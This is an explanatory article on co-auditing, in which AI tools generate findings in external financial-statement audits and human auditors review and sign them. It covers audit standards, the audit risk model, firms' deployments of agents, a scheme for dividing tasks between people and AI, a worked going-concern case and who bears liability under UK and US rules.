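# Co-auditing with AI: who answers for an external audit when people review what machines find

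## What is an external audit, and where does AI enter it?

An external audit is an independent examination of an organisation by someone outside it, ending in a published or formally reported opinion. The most familiar kind is the yearly audit of a company's financial statements: the balance sheet, income statement, cash flow statement and notes. Audit firms now use artificial intelligence (AI) to select, read and assess part of the evidence for their opinions. In co-auditing, AI produces audit findings, and human auditors validate, interpret and take responsibility for them.

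Most of the people who rely on an audit do not order it. They are shareholders, lenders, suppliers and possible investors, who cannot inspect the company's books themselves. The company's directors prepare the accounts. In a UK listed company, the audit committee, a small group of non-executive directors, chooses and oversees the audit firm, the shareholders vote on the appointment, and the company pays the fee. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces the practice to shareholders' need to hold the professional managers of large industrial companies to account. He dates its modern history from 1844, when the British Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act, which required directors to give investors audited statements. He also describes Michael Power's view, from *The Audit Society*, that an audit is a "ritual of verification" whose main product is comfort. If Power is right, readers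 take comfort from an auditor's opinion without seeing the tests behind it, and they may not notice when a machine starts to perform those tests.

### What the opinion promises

In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors and sets their standards. Under its *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 200* (2022), the auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts follow the applicable reporting rules in all material respects. For most companies, this means whether the accounts give a "true and fair view". The opinion gives no assurance that the company is well run or will survive, and a company can fail within a year of receiving a clean opinion.

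A material misstatement is an error or fraud in the accounts that is large or serious enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on them. Suppose a company earns £100 million before tax and the auditor sets the threshold for materiality at £5 million. A £50,000 error in travel costs is far below the threshold. But auditors must consider misstatements together as well as individually, so twenty errors of £400,000 that all inflate profit would exceed it, at £8 million in total. A small payment to a director's relative may also be material because of its nature, whatever its size. Auditors do not have to find misstatements that are immaterial to the accounts as a whole.

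Before giving an opinion, the auditor must reach reasonable assurance, which is a high but not absolute level of confidence. The FRC gives several reasons for this limit. Accounts contain estimates on which competent people differ. Managers may withhold information and fraudsters may forge it, while the auditor has no power of search and no training in authenticating documents. The work also has to end within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost, though cost alone does not excuse skipping a procedure that has no alternative. A material misstatement discovered later therefore does not by itself prove that the auditor broke the standards. That depends on whether the procedures and evidence were good enough in the circumstances. An auditor who cannot get reasonable assurance must qualify the opinion or, where that is not enough, decline to give one or withdraw.

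Audit evidence is the information on which the auditor bases the opinion. It must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. The FRC warns that more evidence may not make up for poor quality, which matters when considering any tool marketed on the volume of evidence it provides.

Professional scepticism is the auditor's duty to keep a questioning mind and to assess evidence critically. Auditors may take a document as genuine unless they have reason to doubt it, but they may not accept weak evidence just because they believe the managers are honest. The FRC says more thought is needed, for example, when a material amount rests on one easily forged document and there are already signs of fraud risk. Government auditors have much the same duties. IDI's *Tool 12.b Monitoring Tool FA* (2025), a checklist for public-sector audits, opens with ethics, scepticism, judgement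 and evidence.

### The chain of review

Firms staff an audit as a pyramid. Junior staff do most of the testing. They match ledger entries to invoices, ask banks to confirm balances, attend stock counts, and write up each test in a working paper. A manager reads those papers, sends back the ones that do not support their conclusions, and takes on harder areas such as estimates. Above the manager, the engagement partner is the named individual in the firm who leads the audit and is responsible for its quality (in the UK, the Responsible Individual). In audits of listed companies, and in other audits the firm considers risky, an engagement quality reviewer from outside the team reviews the most important judgements before the firm issues its report. The US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has separate standards for supervising the team and for this outside review.

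Review of this kind is part of how auditors find problems. The FRC lists supervision and review among the things that make an auditor less likely to pick the wrong procedure, misapply the right one or misread the result. It also requires a written record that would let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand the significant judgements. A manager who doubts a junior's test can read the working paper, question the junior and redo the test.

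AI mostly assists with or takes over the work of junior staff, and its output then goes through the same levels of review. Practitioners quoted in the Journal of Accountancy's *How AI is transforming the audit* give the usual advice that people should review AI output much as they review the work of staff. This works only if AI's mistakes are similar enough to a junior's for the same review to catch them.

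### The audit risk model

Auditors cannot test everything equally hard, so they put most effort where they expect material misstatements. The audit risk model is the usual way to reason about how much effort is enough:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor gives the wrong opinion on accounts that are materially misstated. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to material misstatement before considering the company's controls. Control risk is the chance that those controls fail to prevent the misstatement, or to find and correct it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures then miss it. Inherent risk and control risk belong to the company and exist with or without an audit. The auditor can only assess them, then choose procedures that reduce detection risk far enough.

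A manufacturer books many large sales in the last week of its year, and its auditor wants audit risk on revenue to be no more than 5%. Sales staff earn bonuses on annual figures, so the auditor puts inherent risk at 80%. The company checks most sales, but not all, against delivery notes, so the auditor puts control risk at 50%. Multiplying the two gives 40%, so the acceptable detection risk is 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or 12.5%. The tests therefore need at least an 87.5% chance of catching a material misstatement if there is one. If the auditor finds that nobody checks delivery notes, control risk rises to 100%, the acceptable detection risk halves to 6.25%, and the auditor needs more persuasive evidence.

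If the auditor relies on an AI tool that would miss a material misstatement in those year-end sales 20% of the time, audit risk with the original controls is 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.20, or 8%, which is above the target. If a human reviewer catches half of what the tool misses, detection risk falls to 10% and audit risk to 4%, which is within the target. If the reviewer accepts whatever the tool has passed, audit risk stays at 8%. The case for co-auditing therefore depends heavily on how many of the tool's misses human reviewers catch.

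These percentages are judgements rather than measurements. The FRC calls risk assessment a matter of professional judgement, lets firms express it in numbers or in words, and describes audit risk only as a "function" of its parts. Multiplying the parts is a standard convention. TSCPA's *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement*, for example, describes the risk of material misstatement as the product of inherent and control risk. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1101*, US auditors likewise obtain reasonable assurance by reducing audit risk to an appropriately low level. The model also leaves out false alarms, because audit risk by definition excludes the chance that an auditor concludes that sound accounts are materially misstated. The formula therefore doesn't count the time reviewers lose when a tool flags thousands of legitimate transactions.

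### Four kinds of AI tool

What a tool hands back to the auditor largely settles what the reviewer then has to check.

Some tools give each transaction an anomaly score, which measures how far it departs from the patterns a model has learned from ordinary ledger entries, such as which accounts move together, in what amounts, at what time of the month and under whose login. The auditor gets a list ranked by score. KPMG, one of the "Big Four" accounting firms with Deloitte, EY and PwC, claims that analysis of whole populations can uncover anomalies that sampling alone may miss. This is plausible, because an auditor who samples 100 invoices out of 200,000 will usually miss a handful of odd ones, whereas full-population testing, which means running a procedure over every transaction, at least covers them all. But many transactions score high only because they are rare, fraudulent sales that imitate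 ordinary ones score low, and an invoice that nobody entered in the ledger gets no score.

Extraction tools pull text and figures from documents, such as the amount and date on an invoice or the renewal clause in a lease, and software can then match them to the ledger. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, published in March 2026, lists document matching and contract review among "current and potential uses", without distinguishing between the two. A reviewer can check an extracted figure in seconds by opening the document. This check doesn't establish that the document is genuine, since a forged invoice for £2 million would match a false ledger entry for the same amount.

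Language models generate text, such as drafts and summaries, from patterns learned in very large collections of text. According to the Journal of Accountancy, auditors already use them to summarise contracts, suggest wording for memos and extract the relevant parts of long supporting documents. The FRC also lists meeting minutes and translation as uses, and notes that the models' finite capacity can lead to oversimplified output. Omissions are hard to catch. A summary of board minutes that leaves out a lawsuit reads as smoothly as one that mentions it, and the sure way to find the omission is to read the minutes, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

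Agentic AI pursues a goal over several steps and chooses at least some of those steps itself. Jessie Kanter, a partner at the New York firm Citrin Cooperman, told the Journal of Accountancy that a set of agents at her firm could "soon" take a bank balance from the client's ledger, fill in the working paper, send the bank a confirmation form, compare the reply with the working paper, and call in a person if the two differ. Older automation could run a fixed script of this sort but failed when something in the script changed. An agent can evaluate the result of each step before deciding on the next. The reviewer receives finished work with a conclusion, so an early mistake can be hard to see. If the agent starts from the wrong bank account, the bank may confirm that account's exact balance and the agent will report agreement.

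### What the large firms were using by late 2026

By late 2026, some of the largest firms were using agents for particular tasks on live audits, but audits that agents carried out from start to finish were still experiments. Distinguishing the two takes some care, because most of the information comes from the firms' own announcements, which mix tools already in use with tools still to come.

KPMG (2025) announced in April 2025 that it was deploying agents on its audit platform, KPMG Clara, for expense vouching (matching recorded expenses to supporting documents), accrued expenses and the search for unrecorded liabilities. It was also introducing an AI engine that helps auditors complete disclosure checklists. KPMG promised agents for testing companies' internal controls and analysing financial statements over the following twelve months. *You can expect more from your audit with AI* reports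 that all of KPMG's auditors, more than 95,000 people, use Clara AI.

In April 2026, EY announced the global roll-out of a multi-agent framework inside a platform that serves 130,000 staff and 160,000 audits (EY, 2026). EY says the framework puts AI in all phases of the audit at once, but expects it to support all audit activities only by 2028, so by EY's own account the coverage in 2026 was partial. Some 1.4 trillion lines of journal entries pass through the platform each year, and EY does not say how many of them an agent examines. Cohn (2026), in *PwC puts guardrails on AI in audit with human oversight*, reported that PwC had built up its use of AI over recent years under the firm's controls.

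KPMG's *Audit and Assurance*, a page for US clients, makes the boldest claim, advertising a network of agents in "every phase, from planning to review". This seems to conflict with a Financial Times report of November 2026, carried by The Irish Times as *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026), that nobody had yet used AI across all phases of a large UK audit. Both may be right, since the KPMG page may mean only that some agent is available at each phase, not that agents take one audit through every phase.

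In 2026, KPMG's UK firm ran more than 100 AI agents over the accounts of an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized London-listed companies, in parallel with the ordinary audit. The agents gathered and analysed data, documented the work, suggested next steps and drafted conclusions. A partner signed off the experimental audit, but KPMG did not rely on it for the real audit opinion. Cath Burnet, the firm's UK head of audit, said that the AI had gone deeper than the regular team in several cases and had sometimes asked "better questions". In one area, a person had to step in after an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. KPMG was assessing its own product, and it gave no figures for what the agents and the accountants each found or missed.

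Other whole-audit work was at a similar stage. PwC told the Financial Times that it too had run several "parallel audits" without relying on them. Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to test advanced AI agents in next phase for audits* reported that KPMG planned to pilot "orchestration agents", which choose and launch other agents, in auditing revenue processes and the value of physical assets. KPMG UK plans to extend its own experiment to as many as 20 larger audits. Burnet said the technology was not yet available at the scale needed for thousands of audits, and few companies had data clean enough for agents to use.

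## What is co-auditing, and how does it divide the work?

In co-auditing, people are responsible for findings that AI has produced, but the term has no settled meaning. Some writers use it, or a similar term, to describe auditors working with AI on a company's accounts, while others use it for anyone checking what a chatbot has written.

Co-auditing also differs from a joint audit, an older practice in which a company appoints two audit firms and both sign one opinion. French law has long required joint audits for companies that publish consolidated accounts. The two firms divide the work, review each other's files and are both responsible for the result, and either can refuse to sign. Co-auditing normally involves one firm and one opinion, and the AI has no licence or legal liability. Helman (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace the Statutory Auditor?*, writes that in Poland the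 spread of AI in financial reporting does not change the auditor's formal responsibilities, and that the audit report still needs a signature.

### Where the term comes from

In *Artificial intelligence co-piloted auditing*, Gu, Schreyer and colleagues (2024) proposed that auditors work alongside foundation models, large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. Their method is a "prompt protocol", a series of written instructions that takes the model through an audit task step by step. In an example Schreyer describes on the Frankfurt School blog, an auditor gives OpenAI's language model GPT-4 five prompts in sequence, and it then picks out unusual entries in accounting data, a test that auditors use to look for fraud. Gu and colleagues call this fine-tuning, although fine-tuning usually means changing a model's parameters, which prompts don't do. The quality of the test therefore depends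 heavily on how well the auditor writes the instructions. *AuditCopilot* (Kadir and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models that look for fraud in double-entry bookkeeping, later used the term "AI-augmented auditing" for a similar pairing.

Schreyer writes that the model can perform the test independently once the auditor has taught it. Somebody still has to check the output, which is the subject of *Co-audit*, by Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues at Microsoft (2023). They describe work with generative AI as a cycle in which the user writes a prompt, the system responds, and the user examines the response and accepts it, repairs it or starts again. They call the examination an audit, or a co-audit when a tool helps. The tool doesn't have to use AI. One of their examples, ColDeco, breaks an AI-written spreadsheet calculation into intermediate columns, describes each in plain language,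 and groups the rows that behave alike, so that a user who can't read code can see which rows went wrong.

This is very different from an external audit. Gordon and colleagues distinguish their idea from co-piloted auditing and from algorithmic audit, in which an organisation examines a whole AI system. They considered defining co-audit as a person and an AI auditing together, but rejected this because describing AI as a partner may mislead. The word "co-auditor" may mislead in the same way, since it suggests a colleague who could share the blame. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems, cites Gordon and colleagues but uses "co-audits" in another sense, applying it to end users who report faults in those systems.

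*Can Large Language Models Act As “Co-Auditors”?* (Emekci, 2026) describes the use closest to external audit. In this design, the AI finds evidence, drafts working papers and points out gaps, but never makes a professional judgement or signs. It must cite a source for every claim and withhold a conclusion when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. A log records the documents, prompts and model version behind each output. Emekci suggests a pass mark of at least 95% of statements traceable to a source, with no unsupported material claim, but has not built or tested the system. A draft with a good source for every sentence would meet the pass mark even if the AI had missed the most important document in the file.

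The large firms describe a similar division less precisely. Sebastian Stöckle, who leads innovation and AI for audit at KPMG International, says in AB magazine's *Audit's not so secret agents* that the auditor's role is moving "from execution to steering, review and critical assessment". This description doesn't specify which tasks the AI should take or what the review should consist of.

### Dividing the work by task

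*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026), a November preprint from Jiangxi University of Finance and Economics and the technology company ByteDance, goes into much more detail. It argues that a firm can't decide what to give a language model just by asking what the model does well, because the firm must also decide what people should go on doing. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) divides the work in audits of generative AI.

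Co-auditing divides accounting work into small units, each with a specified input, a distinct output and a test for accepting that output. Extracting a loan balance and deciding whether to add a margin to the bank's loss estimate are separate units, even if the same person does both.

Each unit belongs to one of four stages, according to what it produces. Data acquisition produces evidence, analytical synthesis produces a calculation or comparison, evaluative judgement produces a conclusion, and professional communication produces a memo or report. Each unit is also either information-intensive or evaluative. It is information-intensive if the assumptions are already fixed and a reviewer can check the output by tracing or recomputing it. It is evaluative if accepting the output means choosing between defensible assumptions, deciding whether a source is credible or weighing competing interpretations.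 Combining the four stages with these two categories gives eight cells, and Huang and colleagues propose who should lead in each.

| Stage | Information-intensive work | Evaluative work |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | AI helps extract; a person checks that nothing is missing | A person leads |
| Analytical synthesis | AI leads; a person verifies | AI offers candidates; a person selects one and defends it |
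| Evaluative judgement | AI prepares a structured analysis; a person gives the opinion | A person leads; AI argues against the conclusion |
| Professional communication | AI drafts; a person settles the tone and signs off | A person writes; AI helps with format and citations |

Who leads depends on what a task demands as well as its stage. Comparing a checked figure with an approved limit is a judgement-stage task, but it is information-intensive because anyone can repeat it. Deciding whether to believe a manager's email is evaluative, even while the auditor is still gathering evidence. When a unit of work makes both demands, the auditor should split it if possible and otherwise leave the decision to a person.

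Even where the table lists AI as the lead, Huang and colleagues require five conditions before the work is handed over: (1) the assumptions and acceptance test are fixed; (2) the AI has authorised access to the sources, and somebody has listed the material evidence; (3) the specific version of the tool has passed local checks; (4) a person can independently check the source links and calculations; and (5) a responsible reviewer can resolve exceptions. A condition counts as unmet if nobody knows whether it holds. Huang and colleagues set no general error limit, so a firm would have to choose one before testing. They also say that meeting all five conditions would not prove the delegation safe.

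The scheme is less consistent on extraction. In the table, AI assists and a person checks coverage, but in a list of examples in the same preprint, AI leads the extraction of audit evidence and a person reviews it for relevance. These checks differ because reviewing extracted clauses for relevance does not reveal any that the AI missed.

### From a first estimate to a signed conclusion

For material judgements, Huang and colleagues add a four-step protocol. The auditor first makes an independent estimate, recording a provisional conclusion, the evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100%. The software hides the AI output until the auditor has done this. This is meant to stop auditors from settling on the AI's answer before they have formed their own view, though an auditor who starts with a mistake may become attached to the mistake instead.

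The AI output then appears with its reasoning set out claim by claim, and each claim links to a place in the evidence file. A separate panel lists missing information, unresolved assumptions and facts that would change the recommendation. The tool shows a confidence percentage only if someone has tested whether such percentages match how often it is right. A language model's own stated confidence does not meet that standard.

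The next step is structured verification, in which the auditor rates agreement with the recommendation from 1 to 7, notes any evidence that only the auditor or only the AI consulted, and explains where their reasoning differs. Finally, a qualified person signs a conclusion, which may differ from the AI's. The record includes the first estimate, the AI output and the answers to the verification questions. It must also show whether the auditor addressed each disputed claim, accepted it for a stated reason or withheld a decision.

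Source links help only if somebody reads the linked page. Huang and colleagues searched 1,406 pages of annual reports from HSBC, Barclays and Standard Chartered for 18 figures. A standard keyword search ranked the intended page first for 13 of them and in the top three for all 18. Requiring the amount, year and unit to appear on the same page improved neither result. One search looked for Barclays' £36 million allowance against UK mortgages that had not become significantly riskier since the bank made them. The top result contained £36 million for mortgages, but this was the total of a different adjustment, and the amount for the loans in question was £7 million. An auditor who opened the link and checked only for "36" would have confirmed the wrong figure.

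Software can enforce the steps of an audit without ensuring that the conclusion is sound. Huang and colleagues wrote a program that checks whether a record is complete and its references are consistent. When they gave it an invented record whose written claim was for one amount but whose linked fields identified another, the program accepted it.

### What the test covered

The human test of the scheme measured only whether people could classify work in the same way. Two coders, an accountant and an audit manager with five years' experience at a Big Four firm, separately classified 20 invented case descriptions. They agreed in 19 cases on whether the description was a single unit, needed splitting or was unclear. Their answers matched on the stage in all 20 cases and on the demand in 18, but these counts include three cases that both left uncoded.

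Fourteen cases remain if one keeps only those that both coders treated as single units and could classify. They agreed on the stage in all 14 and on the demand in 12, or 85.7%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement on the demand was 42.3%, so kappa is (0.857 − 0.423) ÷ (1 − 0.423), or about 0.75. This is fairly good for a new scheme, but it comes from two coders and 14 cases. The coders put only 11 of the original 20 cases in the same cell of the table. In the other nine, at least one coder found the case mixed, divisible or unclear, or the two chose opposite demands. Some descriptions were deliberately awkward, so real audit work may be easier or harder to classify.

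No accountant has used the full protocol in an experiment. Huang and colleagues outline an experiment that would compare people working without AI, with fixed AI advice, with required verification, and with verification plus a chance to challenge the AI. Their planning figure is 225 people per group, but they have not recruited anyone. Everyone would record an initial estimate, so the experiment could not show whether that step helps. They state that their findings do not establish "improved professional judgment". Their design always requires a human to be responsible, but it is still unknown whether the added steps make that person more accurate.

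### A going-concern case

Accounts normally assume that a company is a going concern, meaning it will stay in business for the foreseeable future. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, an auditor must decide whether there is substantial doubt that a US public company will do so. Their outline of the example includes loan terms, forecasts, a default notice and managers who expect to refinance.

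Suppose the company owes its bank $60 million. The loan agreement requires cash available for debt payments to be at least 1.25 times the payments due. Managers forecast $18 million of cash against $15 million of payments. The bank has sent a default notice that allows it to demand immediate repayment of the whole loan. The finance director says another lender will replace the loan and produces an email from that lender.

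| Stage | What a reviewer can trace or recompute | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | The 1.25 minimum, the size of the loan and the date of the notice | Whether the email is credible evidence of a new loan |
| Analytical synthesis | 18 ÷ 15 = 1.20 | How far sales might fall short of the forecast |
| Evaluative judgement | 1.20 is below 1.25 | Whether there is substantial doubt about the company's survival |
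| Professional communication | Whether each figure in the memo matches its source | How to defend the conclusion and its caveats |

The audit senior reads the file before seeing any AI output. She records substantial doubt, with 70% confidence, and cites the default notice and the low ratio. She notes that the email might change her mind if it amounts to a commitment.

The AI output then gives the opposite case. It calculates the ratio correctly and mentions the notice, but concludes that the new loan removes the doubt and links to the email as evidence. She opens the email and finds only that the lender would be "happy to discuss terms", with no amount, date or credit approval, so it does not support the claim. She rates her agreement at 2 out of 7 and records the reason.

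She also asks for a calculation in which the refinancing fails and weaker sales cut available cash to $12 million. The ratio falls to 0.80. Anyone can check that division, but whether $12 million is reasonable depends on the company's customers, its costs and its managers' record with earlier forecasts. She still concludes that there is substantial doubt, and the record shows why she rejected the AI's recommendation. The engagement partner can challenge her reasoning instead of choosing between two unexplained answers.

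The AI's arithmetic was all correct, but its conclusion was unsupported. If the senior auditor had checked only what she could recompute, she would have found nothing wrong.

### Four premises behind the signature

Co-auditing assumes that the reviewer can recognise a bad result and does so under working conditions. It also assumes that something directs the reviewer to where the errors are, and that the reviewer has the authority and time to reject the result.

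Whether a reviewer can catch an error depends on both the error and the reviewer. In a 2025 trial described in *Testing Gen AI platforms*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), none of three AI models rounded every year-on-year percentage change correctly. A trainee with a calculator could catch those mistakes, but catching the weak email in the going-concern case takes someone who knows what a binding loan commitment looks like. Experience of reviewing people's work may not transfer well to AI. Gordon and colleagues point out that a reader of a human summary can consider the writer's motives and usual failings, while AI errors have no motive and often involve invented facts. Even tracing printed figures can leave people unsure. When Huang and colleagues' two coders checked the 18 bank figures against their sources, 16 of the 36 responses recorded at least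 one mismatch or unclear point, though an earlier checker had confirmed every figure. Nobody has established how many of the 16 were real errors.

An auditor who can recognise an error when unhurried may still miss it during the busiest month of the year. If AI extracts 2,000 lease terms and each takes two minutes to check, a full review takes nearly 67 hours. Gordon and colleagues warn that AI lets people generate content faster than they can check it, and that checking tools may themselves lead people to rely on AI too much or too little. Experiments are needed to measure how often auditors catch errors under such pressure.

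Reviewers can't examine everything equally closely, so they need some guide to where the errors are. Gordon and colleagues describe a search tool that coloured numbers by the probability the language model had assigned them, which helped users spot wrong information faster. But the colouring won't reveal a mistake the model rated as probable, or anything the AI left out. If the going-concern file also held a letter in which the new lender withdrew, and the AI never retrieved it, every link in the output could work without any leading to the letter. Asking the AI to check itself is a poor substitute. Gordon and colleagues cite a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had given him were real. ChatGPT said they were, he filed them, and a judge fined him for relying on invented cases.

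A reviewer who finds an error must be able to act on it. Huang and colleagues want auditors to be able to suspend the AI workflow when evidence is missing, rather than fill in the remaining boxes. In practice, auditors also need enough staff time and their managers' support. If the firm has budgeted on the assumption that AI output will pass, rejecting a test two days before the deadline means finding staff to repeat it, and perhaps telling the client that the opinion will be late. A senior who expects her manager to overrule her has little reason to raise the problem.

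The person who signs the audit is still responsible for it if a premise fails. *AI related risks in audit*, from the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), notes that under UK guidance the firm and engagement partner remain fully responsible for audit quality. But investors also take the signature as a sign that someone competent examined the work and could have stopped it. If a premise fails, investors still know who is responsible, but they have less reason to believe the accounts.

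In the year-end sales example, audit risk was 8% without an effective reviewer, and the target was 5%. Suppose the tool misses a misstatement. For the reviewer to catch it, something must direct them to the right place, and they must be able to recognise the error, do so under pressure, and get the result rejected. If each of these four steps has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, multiplying the chances gives a catch rate of about 65.6%, and audit risk falls to 0.08 × 0.344, or about 2.8%. If the chance of looking in the right place drops to 30% and the others stay at 90%, the catch rate falls to 22% and audit risk rises to about 6.3%, above the target. If any of the four chances falls to zero, audit risk is 8%, the same as with no reviewer.

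## Who is responsible under today's rules when the AI is wrong?

When an audit opinion rests on a wrong AI finding, the audit firm and the engagement partner are responsible for the opinion, and the company's directors are responsible for the accounts. The tool's developer is usually liable only to the firm that bought it, up to a limit in the contract. No auditing standard makes the tool itself responsible.

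Suppose the auditor of a UK-listed manufacturer licenses an AI tool that reads sales contracts and flags terms that affect when the company may record revenue. The tool reads 3,000 contracts and flags 40. It misses a £12 million December order because it skips an attached scanned letter, which lets the customer return any goods it cannot resell. The company has recorded the whole order as a sale, overstating its profit by £6 million, which is above the £5 million materiality threshold. The audit senior investigates the 40 flagged contracts and accepts the rest. The engagement partner signs a clean opinion, and the customer returns the goods in May.

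In the UK, the main duties and the people who can enforce them are as follows.

| Party | Main duty | Owed to | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool developer | To deliver what the contract promises | The audit firm | The audit firm |
| Audit firm | To use suitable tools and audit with reasonable care | The company, and the public through regulation | The company or its liquidator; the FRC |
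| Engagement partner | To direct and review the work and be satisfied with the evidence | The public through regulation | The FRC |
| Directors | To prepare true and fair accounts and be open with the auditor | The company, and the public through company law | The company; prosecutors; the market regulator |

### What the developer owes

The manufacturer has no contract with the developer, so the developer's main legal risk is a claim from the audit firm. Software suppliers commonly do not promise accurate output, and they cap the damages they will pay. OpenAI's standard terms for business customers, for example, have limited its total liability to the fees paid in the previous twelve months and made the customer responsible for evaluating the output. The largest audit firms can negotiate better terms, but they do not publish them.

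Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, an English court can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit on liability in a supplier's standard terms. Judges are reluctant to do this for a large business that could have negotiated the terms or bought insurance. The Act may not apply to a contract governed by Californian law.

The manufacturer could try to sue the developer directly in negligence, but English courts rarely award damages for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. A developer that never dealt with the manufacturer has a good argument that it took on none. The developer's liability to the manufacturer also matters to the audit firm, because under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 a defendant can recover part of what it pays from anyone else liable for the same damage. If the developer is not liable to the manufacturer,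 the firm can't claim this contribution and can recover only under its capped contract.

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, a category that does not include ordinary audit tools. These providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation, test for accuracy and design the system so that people can oversee it. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include hiring, policing and scoring individuals' credit, but not auditing company accounts. An audit tool could still fall under these duties if the firm put it to a listed use, such as evaluating junior auditors' performance from its logs.

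Makers of general-purpose AI models have separate duties under the Act, including telling businesses that build on their models what those models can and can't do. This would help a tool developer learn, for example, that a model handles scanned pages badly. None of this gives a company or its shareholders a right to damages. Nor does the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which extends strict liability to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, but doesn't cover a company's trading losses.

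Several large firms build their own tools or get them from their international network. The developer and the auditor then share a brand but may be separate legal entities. Under ISQM 1, the international standard on firms' quality management, a national firm remains responsible for its own quality system even when its network supplies the technology.

### What the firm owes

ISQM 1 comes from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards the FRC adopts with UK additions. It treats software as one of a firm's resources, alongside staff and intellectual resources such as manuals. Under paragraph 32(f), the firm must aim to obtain or develop, implement, maintain and use appropriate technological resources. Paragraph 32(h) extends this to resources from outside suppliers. The firm's chief executive or managing partner has ultimate responsibility for the whole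 quality management system.

The guidance attached to these paragraphs suggests that, before introducing an application, a firm might consider whether the input data are complete, whether the application works as designed, and whether its output suits the intended purpose. In the manufacturer's case, the firm should have found out whether the tool read scanned attachments, and told audit teams if it did not. If the firm had never asked, it would struggle to call the tool appropriate. If it had asked, tested the tool on scans and found no problem, its position would be much better, even though the tool failed on this contract.

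The FRC takes the same position on generative and agentic tools. *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), published on 30 March, announced what the FRC called the first guidance of this kind from any audit regulator. The FRC stated that accountability for deploying AI tools and for the quality of audit outputs was unchanged, and that "the human auditor is always accountable". Mark Babington, its executive director of regulatory standards, said that firms and Responsible Individuals answer for audit quality.

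The guidance creates no new offences or exemptions. The FRC says the guidance codifies good practice and does not respond to any identified failings. It leaves the choice of safeguards to professional judgement, and firms are "encouraged to consider" how their tools fit within their duties under the UK version of ISQM 1. If the FRC brought a case over the missed letter, it would therefore rely on the existing standards, though it could point to the guidance as evidence of what a careful firm would have done.

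US firms come under a comparable standard, the PCAOB's *QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control*, on 15 December 2026, a year later than originally planned. It, too, requires a firm to plan for technological resources and resources from third-party providers. Each year the firm must identify what could prevent it from meeting its quality objectives, and part of this is understanding the nature and extent of any third-party resources.

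The PCAOB (2026) softened it in September, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the PCAOB, approved the amendments on 2 November. The PCAOB dropped a requirement that firms auditing more than 100 listed companies have an independent outsider examine how they evaluate their own quality systems. A firm that finds a deficiency in one audit now also has to check for similar ones elsewhere only if the first one led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion.

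This matters for AI because a tool can make the same mistake in every audit that uses it. The missed return letter would meet the test because the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for a material amount of revenue. A US firm would therefore have to investigate its other audits. The firm would not have to do so for a lapse that could not have affected the evidence or the conclusion, even if the same tool caused it.

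### What the engagement partner owes

ISA 220 (Revised), the IAASB's standard on managing quality in a single audit, sets out the partner's duties. The partner must take overall responsibility for quality, and keeps it even when assigning tasks to others. The partner must also be "sufficiently and appropriately involved" throughout the audit to have a basis for deciding whether the significant judgements and conclusions are right. The partner must determine that the team has sufficient and appropriate resources, including technological ones, and act if it doesn't. Before dating the report, the partner must review the file and talk to the team to be satisfied that the evidence is sufficient and appropriate.

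ISA 220 also defines automation bias as a tendency to favour output from automated systems even when human reasoning or contradictory information raises questions about it. The definition appears in the explanatory material, in a list of unconscious biases that can weaken scepticism, so the partner has no separate duty to prevent automation bias. But ignoring a well-known cause of poor scepticism would be hard to defend. If the senior had seen large returns from the same customer in earlier years and still accepted the December order because the tool had not flagged it, the partner should have noticed the conflict when reviewing the work.

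Ethics rules go further, and they cover the senior as well as the partner. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a Code that professional bodies in many countries adopt. Its principle of objectivity forbids accountants to let "undue reliance on" technology compromise their judgement. Under revisions in force since December 2024, an accountant who intends to use a technology's output must determine whether that use is appropriate for the purpose. The Code lists factors to consider, including whether anyone has tested the technology for that purpose, whether the accountant can understand and explain it or has access to an expert who can, and whether the inputs are suitable. Using a firm-approved tool counts in the senior's favour but doesn't settle whether the tool suited these contracts.

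US rules put the partner in much the same position. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1201*, the engagement partner remains fully responsible for the audit even when other team members help. The partner must personally review enough of the file to determine that the significant judgements were appropriate and that the evidence supports the conclusions. An August 2024 SEC document on a related standard, AS 1000, links the partner's supervision to the duty of due professional care (Justia, 2024). A partner who signs without an adequate review can therefore breach both standards.

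AS 1201 is hard to apply to software. Under the standard, the right amount of supervision depends partly on each team member's knowledge, skill and ability, and the supervisor must tell team members what to do and direct them to report significant problems. A supervisor can do this with the senior who ran the contract reader, but not in any ordinary sense with the software itself. The partner therefore has to supervise the tool through the senior, who may know little about how it works.

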